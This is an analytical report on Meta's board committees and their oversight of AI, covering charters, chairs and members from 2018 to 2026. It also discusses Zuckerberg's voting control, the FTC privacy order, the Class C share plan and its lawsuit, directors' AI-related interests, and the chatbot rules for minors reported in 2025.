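# How Meta's board committees divide oversight of AI risk, and who chairs them

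## Meta's board, its committees and who controls the vote

Meta's board divides oversight of artificial intelligence between two committees. The Audit & Privacy Committee oversees legal and policy compliance for products that use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video). Its chair is Nancy Killefer, a former senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. The Risk & Strategy Committee reviews technology strategy. Its chair is Charles Songhurst, a technology investor who once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft. The board created both committees in June 2025 to replace two older ones.

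A third committee, Compensation, Nominating & Governance, is the only one that may recommend that a director join or leave Audit & Privacy, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Peggy Alford of eBay chairs it. The committee also sets executive pay and proposes candidates for the board. Shareholders elect the directors, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, controls about 61% of the votes.

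### Proxy statements, charters and what oversight involves

A company listed in the United States sends its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, which describes the directors, their pay and their committees, and lists the matters for a vote. In its April 2026 statement, Meta asked shareholders to elect twelve directors, ratify the choice of auditor and vote on ten shareholder proposals. The statement also includes a table that assigns primary responsibility for each kind of risk to the full board, a committee or senior management. A committee charter is the board's written statement of one committee's membership rules and duties. Meta publishes the charters of its three standing committees on its investor website.

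Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) allow the board to change these assignments. It can form committees, move duties from one to another or disband them, but it must first consult the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee and comply with the law and the company's other legal obligations. The board can also amend the guidelines, or waive them in exceptional circumstances if it discloses the waiver.

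Meta's senior managers handle risk day to day, and the board and its committees oversee their work. The managers identify and assess the main risks, decide how to reduce them, and report to the board and its committees. The committees also hear from the internal audit department and outside advisers. Directors may question any manager directly, and a committee can hire its own advisers at Meta's expense. Under ordinary board practice, a committee's chair sets its agenda and speaks for it to the full board. Meta's full board receives regular reports from every committee.

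Most of these directors have demanding jobs elsewhere, and the full board met eight times in 2025, so they depend heavily on what managers choose to show them. Outsiders see even less, because the guidelines require directors to keep board discussions confidential and forbid them to speak to the media about Meta without approval from its communications team. The proxy statement shows who is responsible for overseeing generative AI, but it is much harder to learn how well they do it.

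### The duty of oversight

Meta is incorporated in Delaware, where the law sets a minimum standard for board oversight. Since a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, the state's courts have held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks, especially legal ones, to the board's attention. They also must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, so a board that tried but did the job poorly will usually win.

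The duty of oversight also concerns lawbreaking more than bad business decisions. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed in their oversight by missing the danger in subprime mortgages, because it considered that a business risk. By the same logic, a Meta director probably faces more legal risk from ignoring evidence that a chatbot breaks privacy law than from backing an AI strategy that turns out to be reckless.

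Meta's directors have already faced a large claim of this kind, over privacy. Shareholders, including the California state teachers' pension fund, brought a derivative action in the Court of Chancery, suing the directors on the company's behalf so that any recovery would benefit the company. On 20 November 2025 the parties signed Meta's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), which would end the case. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025), the investors accused Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to correct repeated violations of users' privacy. They said the board had mishandled the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. They also said it had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection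 agency, $5 billion partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

The trial stopped in July 2025, but the $190 million settlement figure became public only in November. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, an investor campaign page, ranks it as the second-largest settlement on record in a derivative case about oversight. The page argues for changing Meta's share structure and treats the case as proof of bad governance. That goes too far, because the case settled before any judgment on whether the directors had breached their duty. The settlement does show that oversight claims against this board can lead to large payments. According to the *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the deal still needed the court's approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 April 2026.

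### What the FTC order requires of the board

The $5 billion settlement also produced the FTC's 2020 privacy order, which constrains the board more tightly than the general duty of oversight does. Meta must keep a comprehensive privacy program that an independent committee of directors oversees, and an independent nominating committee must propose that committee's members. The Audit & Privacy Committee now oversees the program, and the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee proposes the Audit & Privacy members.

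Meta says that under the order, its Audit & Privacy committee oversees the choice and performance of the employees who run the privacy program. The committee also oversees the selection of an outside assessor, who examines Meta's privacy practices every two years, and it reviews the results. Its members must meet the ordinary rules for audit committees, plus the order's requirements for independence and baseline privacy and compliance experience. Members of the nominating committee must also meet the order's independence requirements. For Risk & Strategy, Meta lists only the ordinary independence rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade.

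A federal regulator's order restricts who can sit on the committee that oversees generative AI compliance. That is a real safeguard, though it covers AI partly by accident, because the board happened to assign the subject to this committee. The order concerns privacy, and Meta lists generative AI under "product compliance", separately from the privacy program. On that description, the board could probably move most AI questions to another committee without breaching the order, except where they involve personal data.

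### Two classes of shares and a controlled company

Meta's shareholders elect its directors, but their shares do not all carry equal votes. Class A shares, the kind the public buys, have one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Zuckerberg holds, have ten. According to the PRI campaign page, he has an economic interest of about 14% in the company and more than 61% of the votes. By October 2026 his voting share was 60.6%.

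Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares present or represented by proxy at its annual meeting on 27 May 2026. At ten votes each, the Class B shares carried about 3.4 billion votes, enough to outvote all the Class A shares present by nearly two to one.

Meta is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because one person holds most of the voting power. Such companies must have an independent audit committee, but they don't need a majority of independent directors, and they don't have to leave pay and nominations to independent directors. Meta mostly declines these exemptions. It commits in the guidelines to an independent majority, and eleven of the twelve directors it nominated in 2026 count as independent, all except Zuckerberg. The board may nominate only people whom the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee has already recommended.

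These worthwhile rules govern only who reaches the ballot. Zuckerberg's votes decide any contest after that. He can use them to replace directors every year, because all directors serve one-year terms as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes. If Class B lost that majority, Meta would move to staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for anyone else to replace the board quickly.

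### Zuckerberg as chairman and Kimmitt as lead independent director

Zuckerberg sits on no committee. As chairman he schedules and presides over the board's meetings, and as chief executive he runs the management that the board is supposed to monitor. The board defends his holding both roles by arguing that nobody knows the business better and that his large shareholding gives him a stake in its long-term success.

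When one person holds both posts, the guidelines require the independent directors to appoint a lead independent director each year. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy secretary of the US Treasury and ambassador to Germany, has held the position since March 2020. He is now senior international counsel at the law firm WilmerHale. He too sits on no standing committee.

His powers are mainly over procedure. He works with Zuckerberg on the agenda and can add an item without his agreement if he gives advance notice. He can call a special meeting of the board or a meeting of the independent directors alone, and he chairs the sessions they hold without management. He passes their views to Zuckerberg, helps evaluate him as chief executive, and leads the board when the chairman has, or may seem to have, a conflict of interest. He can therefore make sure the board discusses a risk even if the chief executive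 would prefer not to. He has no veto, and he must be re-elected each year like the other directors.

### The plan for non-voting Class C shares

A serious conflict of that kind arose in 2026 over a plan to create a third class of shares with no votes. Kimmitt, Songhurst and Tony Xu, the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash, formed a special committee to negotiate the plan with Zuckerberg. The board approved it on 19 October on the committee's unanimous recommendation. Shareholder approval followed the next day, without a meeting. Seven holding entities bearing the Chan Zuckerberg or CZI name signed a written consent for their 315,826,951 Class B shares, which carried 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve the plan (*Information Statement*, Meta, 2026). The other shareholders received the statement for information only. The change to Meta's certificate of incorporation takes effect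 on 19 January 2027.

Every holder of a Class A or Class B share would receive one Class C share for it. Since the new shares carry no votes and go to everyone in proportion, issuing them would not change Zuckerberg's 60.6% of the vote, but he could sell some of them without losing votes. Until now, he could turn a large part of his holding into cash only by giving up Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, describes an agreement that lets him sell 20% of his new Class C shares freely. For each share he sells from the other 80%, he must also give up a voting share or convert a Class B share into Class A. Each quarter in which he stays on full-time as an executive or as executive chair lifts this restriction from another 2.5% of the Class C shares he first received, so it would end after 32 such quarters, or eight years.

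If he starts with a 14% economic interest and Meta issues no new shares, selling the first 20% of his original Class C shares would reduce that interest to about 12.6%. Selling all of them after the restrictions lapse would leave him with about 7%, but still 60.6% of the votes. Meta could also award him more Class C shares through later dividends, which depend on its share price reaching very high targets.

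The board also argues for the plan on the grounds that Meta could use Class C shares to raise money, pay employees and buy companies without diluting anyone's votes. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, makes the same point about recruiting AI researchers. Meta announced in October that it would raise $97.5 billion in equity, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Meta因股东诉讼暂缓发行无投票权C类股 原计划集资975亿美元* (2026).

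Even so, his majority was in no immediate danger. *Meta无投票权股息计划突遭暂停 诉讼或拖累AI资本运作* (中财网, 2026), another Chinese report, gives a share price of about $573. At that price, raising the entire $97.5 billion in ordinary Class A stock would have lowered his share of the votes only to about 59%. The plan makes more difference over a decade, when share issues and his own stock sales could otherwise have ended his majority.

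Two union funds and two individual investors sued on 27 October, accusing Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). They say he first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, and that the special committee called this "excessive". They say he then "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any new issue of voting shares and to leave California, where he faced a proposed wealth tax that the share sales could help him pay. The shares he could sell at once would be worth about $23.8 billion. These are allegations, and the drop from 20 shares to one suggests that the committee did bargain. Meta says the new class gives it more flexibility in financing AI and benefits shareholders.

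The complaint also alleges that Kimmitt, Songhurst and Xu lacked independence from Zuckerberg. This matters for AI oversight because Songhurst chairs Risk & Strategy and Xu sits on the committee that controls appointments to Audit & Privacy. A finding against them would not automatically disqualify either man from those posts, since Delaware courts judge independence deal by deal and Nasdaq applies its own test, but it would make the proxy statement's use of the word "independent" less credible.

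The plaintiffs can cite a recent injunction from the same court against a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, though the court has since let Cloudflare seek immediate review, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. In Meta's case, the court first set an injunction hearing for early January. Meta then agreed to issue no Class C shares before a ruling, and Zuckerberg waived the deadline for the dividend. The amended certificate creating the new class still takes effect on 19 January, according to Dobler (2026), in *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*. The trial is in April 2027.

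## Which committees oversaw AI before June 2025

By April 2024 Meta's board had assigned oversight of AI to its Privacy Committee, and on 30 May 2024 it added AI to that committee's charter. Meta's April 2022 proxy statement did not name AI among any committee's responsibilities. The Audit & Risk Oversight Committee oversaw most of the other non-financial risks, but its 2022 and 2024 charters do not mention AI.

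### The audit committee's wider charter of 2018

At the end of May 2018, the board of Facebook (now Meta) had only two standing committees, Audit and Compensation & Governance, according to its governance guidelines at the time. Neither was responsible for overseeing risk across the company, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal that spring made this gap hard to defend. Two investors, the Park Foundation and Trillium Asset Management, proposed a separate risk committee. Facebook opposed the proposal, saying the audit committee already monitored risk well enough, according to a 2023 letter to shareholders from Harrington Investments, a California firm that later campaigned for such a committee.

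The proposal failed. Harrington blames only the dual-class shares, but its own later proposal, printed in Meta's *2022 Proxy Statement*, puts support at "more than 45%" of independent shareholders, which is probably still short of a majority.

The board then changed the audit committee anyway. Facebook's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2018) took effect on 14 June and gave the committee a new name and four purposes. Three concerned the outside auditor, the accounts and internal audit, and the fourth was to oversee "certain risk exposures". Open MIC's *Following pressure from shareholders Facebook board adopts new focus on privacy*, an article from a shareholder advocacy group, lists what these were. At least once a year the committee had to review three subjects with management:

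- privacy and data use, including compliance with an earlier FTC order and the EU's data protection law
- community safety and security, meaning the main ways in which people could use Facebook's services to cause harm or undermine public safety
- cybersecurity

Erskine Bowles, a former White House chief of staff, chaired the committee at the time. Business Insider's *Facebook quietly made a huge concession to shareholders* suggested that the safety duty referred to fake news and election interference. The duty suited those problems well because it dealt with people misusing the services. It was less suited to a recommendation algorithm that harmed teenagers without anyone breaking a rule, and would have been less suited to a badly behaved chatbot too. "Huge" overstates the concession, because the investors had asked for a new committee and the board instead added duties to the existing one.

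### Privacy moves out and social responsibility moves in

The audit committee oversaw privacy until 2020, when the FTC order required an independent committee for it. Facebook's *Charter of the Privacy Committee of the Board of Directors*, effective 12 May 2020, gave the new committee principal responsibility for "privacy and data use matters".

In February 2021 the board added environmental sustainability and social responsibility to the audit committee's work. By April 2022, Meta defined social responsibility as content governance (roughly, setting and enforcing rules on what users may post), community safety and security, human rights and civil rights. The committee also oversaw financial and enterprise risk, legal compliance and cybersecurity. The full board kept oversight of strategic and operational risk, so a decision to spend heavily on a new technology would naturally have gone to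 it.

The audit committee could also take up any other risk it thought necessary. It may well have discussed AI on that basis before 2024, but shareholders could not have learned this from its list of duties.

### How the audit charter changed between 2022 and 2024

In the same April 2022 proxy statement, the board asked shareholders to vote against an outside review of the audit committee. It cited the committee's charter, which required it to review each year how people could use Meta's services to cause harm or undermine public safety. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee* (2022), effective on 8 September, drops that duty and instead requires an annual review of "major ESG risk exposures" (environmental, social and governance risks). It does not mention content governance, integrity, youth well-being, new technology or AI.

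The committee probably kept some oversight of the subject, since the April 2024 proxy statement still lists content governance and community safety among its responsibilities. But the board had defended the committee by citing a specific written duty, then replaced that duty with a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything, which made the committee harder to hold to account.

The charter Meta had online in April 2024 states the committee's purpose in the same words as the September 2022 version. Under the 2022 text, the Privacy Committee already oversaw risks and internal audit work related to privacy and data use. Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024), effective 30 May, adds "product compliance" to both the risk and internal audit provisions and gives the Privacy Committee the review of legal compliance in all three areas. The audit committee kept cybersecurity, ESG,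 and financial and enterprise risk.

### AI goes to the privacy committee

The other half of that change is in Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024), which took effect on the same day. The board renamed the Privacy Committee and made it principally responsible for product compliance. The charter specifies three areas of it: content governance and integrity, youth and well-being, and "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". (Integrity here means keeping abuse off the platforms. Elsewhere the charter uses the word, capitalised, in the FTC order's sense of sound user data.)

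The risk table in Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2024), dated 19 April, assigns artificial intelligence and youth well-being to the Privacy Committee, under "other privacy and product-related matters". The committee's May charter formalised that arrangement about six weeks later. Content governance was still with the audit committee in the proxy statement that shareholders had when they voted at the annual meeting on 29 May. It moved to the Privacy Committee the next day.

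| Subject | Proxy statement, April 2022 | Proxy statement, April 2024 | Charters of 30 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Not named | Privacy | Privacy & Product Compliance |
| Youth well-being | Not named | Privacy | Privacy & Product Compliance |
| Content governance | Audit & Risk Oversight | Audit & Risk Oversight | Privacy & Product Compliance |
| Integrity | Not named | Not named | Privacy & Product Compliance |
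| Community safety, human rights, civil rights | Audit & Risk Oversight | Audit & Risk Oversight | Not named; ESG risk stays with Audit & Risk Oversight |
| Cybersecurity | Audit & Risk Oversight | Audit & Risk Oversight | Audit & Risk Oversight |
| New technology in general | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The April 2024 proxy statement is inconsistent about which committee oversaw which topics. Its risk table assigns youth well-being to the Privacy Committee, but in opposing two shareholder proposals on children's safety and minimum ages, the board says it oversees the topic through the audit committee. The risk table also includes AI, but the fuller list of the Privacy Committee's responsibilities in the same document does not. That list does include the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, which was not there in 2022. Perhaps the board was already using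 the committee for many kinds of new regulatory problems and had not fully updated its documents.

"Development and implementation" on its face covers how Meta builds its models as well as how it uses them, but the committee's duties on AI were much less specific than its duties on privacy. For privacy, the committee had to get a briefing from management every quarter, meet the outside assessor without managers present, and approve or reject the staff chosen to run the program. Meta could not remove any of them without a majority vote of the committee. For AI, Meta required only that the committee "provide oversight of the Company's product compliance" and oversee related internal audit work. The charter set no schedule for reports on AI, called for no outside assessor, and gave the committee no say in who ran AI safety.

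The committee could investigate anything within its scope and had full access to the company's records and staff, which gave active directors considerable power. But the charter let them decide how much to use it. The charter also treated AI as a branch of compliance, which focused the directors on whether products met Meta's legal and policy obligations. Whether Meta should build a given system at all remained closer to strategy, which the 2024 risk table leaves to the full board.

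### What the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee held

The Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee had no role in overseeing AI. Neither Meta's *Charter of the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee* (2022) nor its *Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee Charter* (2023) mentions AI. The main addition in 2023 was a duty to approve policies for clawing back executives' pay. The 2022 and 2024 proxy statements list the risks the committee oversees as those arising from pay, corporate governance and succession.

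It did control appointments to the Privacy Committee, as it now does for the Audit & Privacy Committee. It also had to check every year that each member still qualified. The criteria did not require knowledge of AI, and the board did not add such a requirement when it put AI in the Privacy Committee's charter.

The committee could also influence AI risk in one indirect way, through its annual review of whether Meta's pay encouraged "undue or inappropriate risk taking". That review could in principle have included bonuses that rewarded managers for releasing an AI product too early, but it fell far short of overseeing AI risk.

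The overlap in membership may have caused some confusion. Peggy Alford chaired this committee and also sat on the Privacy Committee, where she took part in overseeing AI. When she was about to become chair in 2022, Meta expected her to leave the Privacy Committee and planned to name a replacement, but she was on it in April 2024. She was therefore among the privacy members her own committee vetted. Before joining the board, she had spent about 18 months as chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation. The board judged that this did not affect her independence, citing her short time there and her conduct as a director.

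### Chairs, members and meetings

The proxy statements of 2022 and 2024 show stable leadership. Each reports the number of meetings for the previous calendar year.

| Proxy year | Committee | Chair | Other members | Meetings in previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Audit & Risk Oversight | Tracey Travis | Peggy Alford, Nancy Killefer | 10 |
| 2022 | Privacy | Nancy Killefer | Peggy Alford, Robert Kimmitt | 9 |
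| 2022 | Compensation, Nominating & Governance | Peter Thiel until the May annual meeting, then Peggy Alford | Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston, Tony Xu | 9 |
| 2024 | Audit & Risk Oversight | Tracey Travis | Peggy Alford, John Arnold, Nancy Killefer, Hock Tan | 10 |
| 2024 | Privacy | Nancy Killefer | Peggy Alford, Robert Kimmitt | 6 |
| 2024 | Compensation, Nominating & Governance | Peggy Alford | Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston, Tony Xu | 6 |

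Travis, who chaired the audit committee, was chief financial officer of the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. Killefer chaired the Privacy Committee when it took on oversight of AI, and its three members were still in place under the new charter. She has therefore led committee oversight of AI longer than anyone else on the board.

The Privacy Committee met six times in 2023, the year before its remit grew, down from nine times in 2021. The full board also met less often, going from twelve meetings to eight. These counts don't show how long the meetings lasted or what the directors discussed.

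Its members were a former consultant, a lawyer who had served as a diplomat and Treasury official, and a former payments executive. The board's technology founders and chief executives sat on other committees. Andreessen, Houston of the file-storage company Dropbox, and Xu were on the committee that handled pay and nominations, while Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, was on the audit committee. This division was sensible for checking compliance with a privacy order. It looks weaker for judging the development of AI, because the members would have had to rely heavily on Meta's managers or on experts they hired.

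### The proposal to review the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee

In 2022, Harrington Investments asked Meta's shareholders to call for an independent assessment, with a published summary, of how well the audit committee oversaw risks to public safety and the public interest. The firm argued that the committee's broader 2018 charter had not prevented damaging revelations, including advertisements for alcohol and weight-loss drugs aimed at minors, militia groups organising on Facebook, and internal research on how Instagram affected girls. It suggested that the committee might need more outside experts, more training and a way for employees to report problems anonymously.

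The board replied in Meta's 2022 proxy statement that an outside assessment would not produce "appreciably better direction or performance". It said the committee already received regular reports from management on safety and human rights, and that the board assessed every committee each year. An outside firm interviews the directors for these annual assessments, but the firm reports to the board, and shareholders do not see the results.

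Harrington tried again in 2023, joined by the union federation AFL-CIO and a member of the campaign group Ekō. The new proposal, in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Performance Review of Audit and Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), was more pointed. It cited the directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law and called for the review to establish how often managers brought "red flag" issues to the board and how deeply the directors considered them. According to Harrington Investments, the board answered that an independent party was already assessing the internal audit function, including the committee's oversight of it. Harrington correctly objected that this assessment would stay private and did not address public well-being. But its own evidence was also incomplete, since its list of scandals shows that Meta had serious problems but not what the committee knew or did about them, which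 only a review of the kind Harrington wanted could have established.

The proposal lost both times. Meta reported 552 million votes for and 4.72 billion against in May 2022, or 10.5% support, and 334 million for and 4.69 billion against in May 2023, or 6.7%.

Zuckerberg's shares account for most of the opposition. If all the Class B votes present went against the proposal, about 34% of the remaining votes supported it in 2022, close to the 35% that Ekō reports, and about 22% did in 2023. So support fell by about a third among ordinary shareholders too, even though Meta's share price had collapsed in the meantime and Harrington had cited the collapse in its case for the proposal.

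The proposal was not among the ten shareholder proposals on the 2024 ballot. Harrington may have given up, but Meta could also have refused it. US securities rules let a company exclude a proposal for three years if shareholders have voted on the subject twice in five years and support was below 15% the second time. Because Zuckerberg's votes count towards the total, the proposal would have needed about half of all the votes cast by other shareholders to reach 15% in 2023.

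Neither version mentioned AI. After May 2024, a review of the audit committee alone would have missed the committee responsible for AI, although Alford and Killefer sat on both.

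## The committees since June 2025 and their chairs

On 1 June 2025, Meta's board replaced its separate audit and privacy committees with an Audit & Privacy Committee, which took over most of their work, and created a Risk & Strategy Committee. The Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee continued under a new charter of the same date. Meta's investor site still hosts older charters, so the date on a charter matters when looking up a committee's duties.

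The board has said little about why it did this. In the letter that opens Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the proxy statement for the May 2026 annual meeting, lead independent director Robert Kimmitt says the directors believe the change has "enhanced board effectiveness". He describes Risk & Strategy as focused on "forward-looking decision-making and risk calibration", but doesn't explain what was wrong with the old structure. Some investors may have pressed for the change, since Meta's meetings with shareholders covered committee structure and workload, but the meetings it counts ran until March 2026, long after the board had acted. Convenience was probably another reason. In 2024 Killefer and Alford sat on both of the older committees, and the board kept having to decide which committee should take a new subject.

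| Committee | Chair | Other members since May 2026 | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit & Privacy | Nancy Killefer | Peggy Alford, John Arnold | 5 (from June) |
| Risk & Strategy | Charles Songhurst | Marc Andreessen, John Arnold, Dana White | 2 (from June) |
| Compensation, Nominating & Governance | Peggy Alford | John Elkann, Andrew Houston, Tony Xu | 6 (full year) |
| Audit & Risk Oversight | Disbanded June 2025 | | 6 (until June) |
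| Privacy & Product Compliance | Disbanded June 2025 | | 3 (until June) |

The *Management* page on Meta's investor site listed the same chairs and members after the 2026 annual meeting, and they appear not to have changed since.

The two old committees met nine times in the first five months of 2025. Audit & Privacy, which took over most of their work, met five times in the next seven months. Some of that drop is harmless, because one meeting can now cover what used to take two, and audit committees tend to be busiest early in the year, when they review the annual accounts. But the merged committee also met less often than the old audit committee had on its own.

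### Audit & Privacy

Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) gives Killefer and her colleagues a long list of duties. They hire and supervise the outside auditor, review the quarterly and annual accounts, and oversee internal audit, tax and treasury policy. They also approve transactions between Meta and its directors or executives, and they took over the old privacy committee's duties under the FTC order.

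The twelfth item on the list makes the committee responsible for product compliance, including cybersecurity, generative AI, youth well-being and integrity. Meta also says the committee oversees content governance and environmental strategy, though the charter mentions neither.

On AI, the new charter mentions only "generative AI", whereas the May 2024 charter of the old privacy committee covered "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". Read literally, the new wording leaves out the systems that rank posts and choose advertisements. It also no longer mentions how Meta develops its models, so a director who wanted to ask about model training had firmer textual support in 2024. The drafters may not have intended to narrow the committee's role. The list of subjects is only illustrative, and a ranking algorithm is still part of a product that has to comply with the law.

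Like its predecessor, the charter sets no timetable for discussing AI. The committee must review Meta's general legal compliance program with management at least once a year, and AI could come up then. Otherwise, Killefer decides when the committee discusses AI, since she sets the agenda. The committee has three members and a lot of accounting and privacy work that it cannot postpone, so AI could easily get too little time.

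Killefer is also the only member remaining from before May 2026. Until then she served with Tracey Travis, the former audit chair, and Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom. Both then retired from the board, and Alford and Arnold replaced them. Arnold is a former energy trader who now runs a philanthropic organisation with his wife. The committee that Alford chairs made the required recommendation for her own appointment.

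Alford and Killefer both qualify as financial experts under US securities rules. The board cites all three members' experience in finance, compliance and business leadership, but does not cite AI expertise for any of them. They seem well suited to overseeing an audit but, like the old privacy committee, would need a lot of outside help to judge whether an AI model is safe.

### Risk & Strategy

Songhurst's committee reviews the company's strategic priorities with management, and particular initiatives in technology, product development, the use of assets, partnerships and lines of business. It then advises the board on how to balance growth against the company's exposure to risk. Despite its name, it is not the board's main risk committee. The full board keeps responsibility for "strategic and business risk management", and Audit & Privacy oversees Meta's policies and procedures for assessing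 and managing risk.

Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) is just over a page long and mentions neither AI nor safety. The duty to weigh growth against risk comes closest to covering either. Songhurst could use it to ask whether a new model is worth releasing at all, which a compliance committee may never ask. But his committee can only make recommendations, and the charter does not require management to bring it any particular decision.

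The charter also does not require members to be independent. The board can appoint and remove them as it likes, and the charter would allow it to add Zuckerberg or another executive who was also a director. Meta says in the proxy statement that all four current members are independent under Nasdaq rules, but this does not assure shareholders that future members will be. The charters of the other two committees both require members to be independent.

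Songhurst is the only director for whom the board specifically cites AI experience, which he gained as an investor. Before joining the board in December 2024, he served on the Meta Advisory Group, an outside panel. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. White runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts business, and the board values his experience of building brands and audiences. He was one of two directors who attended less than 75% of their board and committee meetings in 2025. Meta says he attended at least 70% and attributes his absences to unavoidable conflicts.

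Arnold is the only director on both committees that deal with AI. The charters require the committees to coordinate but do not specify how, so coordination may depend largely on him and on what the two chairs report to the full board.

### Directors' interests in AI companies

The board reviews each director's independence every year, and for 2025 it disclosed two AI deals that involved directors' investments. Meta bought WaveForms AI, a start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz had a stake. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, sits on the board committee that reviews technology strategy and partnerships. Meta also invested in partnerships run by the venture capital firm NFDG, including one in which Patrick Collison had an interest. Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, sits on no board committee.

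The board concluded that neither deal interferes with the director's independent judgment, but it doesn't disclose the price of either deal or the size of the stakes. It explains that the other ties it considered, such as eBay and DoorDash buying advertisements on Meta's platforms, were ordinary purchases on standard terms. It gives no comparable explanation for WaveForms or NFDG. Both conclusions may well be right, but shareholders don't have enough information to check them.

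Tan's case involved far more money. Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025 for components and for design and engineering work, some of it presumably for AI, since Broadcom helps design Meta's own AI chips. Nasdaq does not treat a director as independent if he is an executive of a supplier that gets more than 5% of its revenue from the company. Tan passed that test because Meta's payments were less than 4% of Broadcom's revenue, which was about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year. The board also found that the business did not affect his judgment. But he sat on the committee that approves such transactions, though under ordinary practice he would have stayed out of any vote on Broadcom. The problem ended when he retired in May 2026.

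Arnold has a more distant interest. He chairs Grid United, which develops long-distance power lines, and AI data centres are increasing demand for electricity. The board's independence findings mention no dealings between Grid United and Meta.

These reviews are designed to identify ties between a director and Meta, not financial interests in the wider AI industry, which matter more for AI safety. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI start-ups, and Songhurst is a technology investor whose holdings do not appear in the board's findings. An investor in AI companies can be independent of Zuckerberg and still gain from an industry that moves quickly under light rules. That doesn't make either man's advice wrong, but independence under Nasdaq's rules is weak evidence that the committee will argue for caution.

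### Compensation, Nominating & Governance

Meta's *Charter of the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee* (2025) gives Alford's committee no duty to oversee AI. The committee influences AI oversight indirectly, mostly by controlling appointments to Audit & Privacy. It also advises the board on committee structure, so a proposal for a dedicated AI safety committee would normally go through Alford.

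The committee can't use pay to influence Zuckerberg, because he takes a salary of $1 and gets no bonus or share awards. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the October filing on the Class C share plan, the board has consistently decided, through this committee, that his existing shareholding aligns his interests with those of other shareholders. The other executives do receive bonuses, which Meta designs to focus them on its company priorities. One of the four priorities for 2025 was to make progress on "societal issues related to our business", which the committee could presumably interpret to include AI safety.

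But the committee may have no say over the pay of Meta's Chief AI Officer, who runs the process for testing the company's most advanced models. It has to set pay only for executive officers, and the April 2026 proxy statement does not list the Chief AI Officer among them. The committee has delegated share awards for other employees to Alford, chief financial officer Susan Li and chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney, any of whom can approve an award alone. If the Chief AI Officer is not an executive officer, as the list implies, no committee of directors has to decide whether that person's pay rewards speed or care.

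### Chatbot rules for minors

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on acceptable chatbot behaviour allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages.

This case is the easiest to assign because it involved generative AI and young people's well-being, both of which are named in the Audit & Privacy charter. The rules probably predate June 2025. If so, the former Privacy & Product Compliance Committee, which Killefer also chaired, was responsible first.

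It is much less clear what she and her colleagues were supposed to do. The charter requires them to oversee compliance, but not to approve or even read the rules for a chatbot. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so a manager could have accurately told the committee that the product followed company policy, even though the policy itself was the problem. A committee that checks only whether products comply with the rules can miss a bad rule, unless a director asks to see it or the rule also breaks the law.

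Kimmitt's letter says the board oversaw management's work on youth well-being, integrity and content governance during the year, but it does not mention the chatbot rules. Meta's published material does not show whether the directors learned of the rules from their own staff or from the press, or whether they demanded the changes or only heard about them afterwards.

### Spending on AI infrastructure

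Building data centres on a huge scale is a strategic decision, and the charters divide oversight of it between several groups of directors. Risk & Strategy can review the plan and advise on whether the growth justifies the risk. The full board keeps responsibility for strategic risk. Audit & Privacy oversees treasury policy, financial risk and the accounts, so questions about debt or how quickly the chips lose value would go there. None of the three charters sets a sum above which management must consult a committee.

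In his letter, Kimmitt credits the whole board with overseeing "AI strategy and infrastructure initiatives", including major financial transactions, and does not single out a committee. The Risk & Strategy committee met twice in the seven months after its creation, while the full board met eight times over the year. The board therefore probably did most of this work itself, and the committee's part looks small, at least in 2025.

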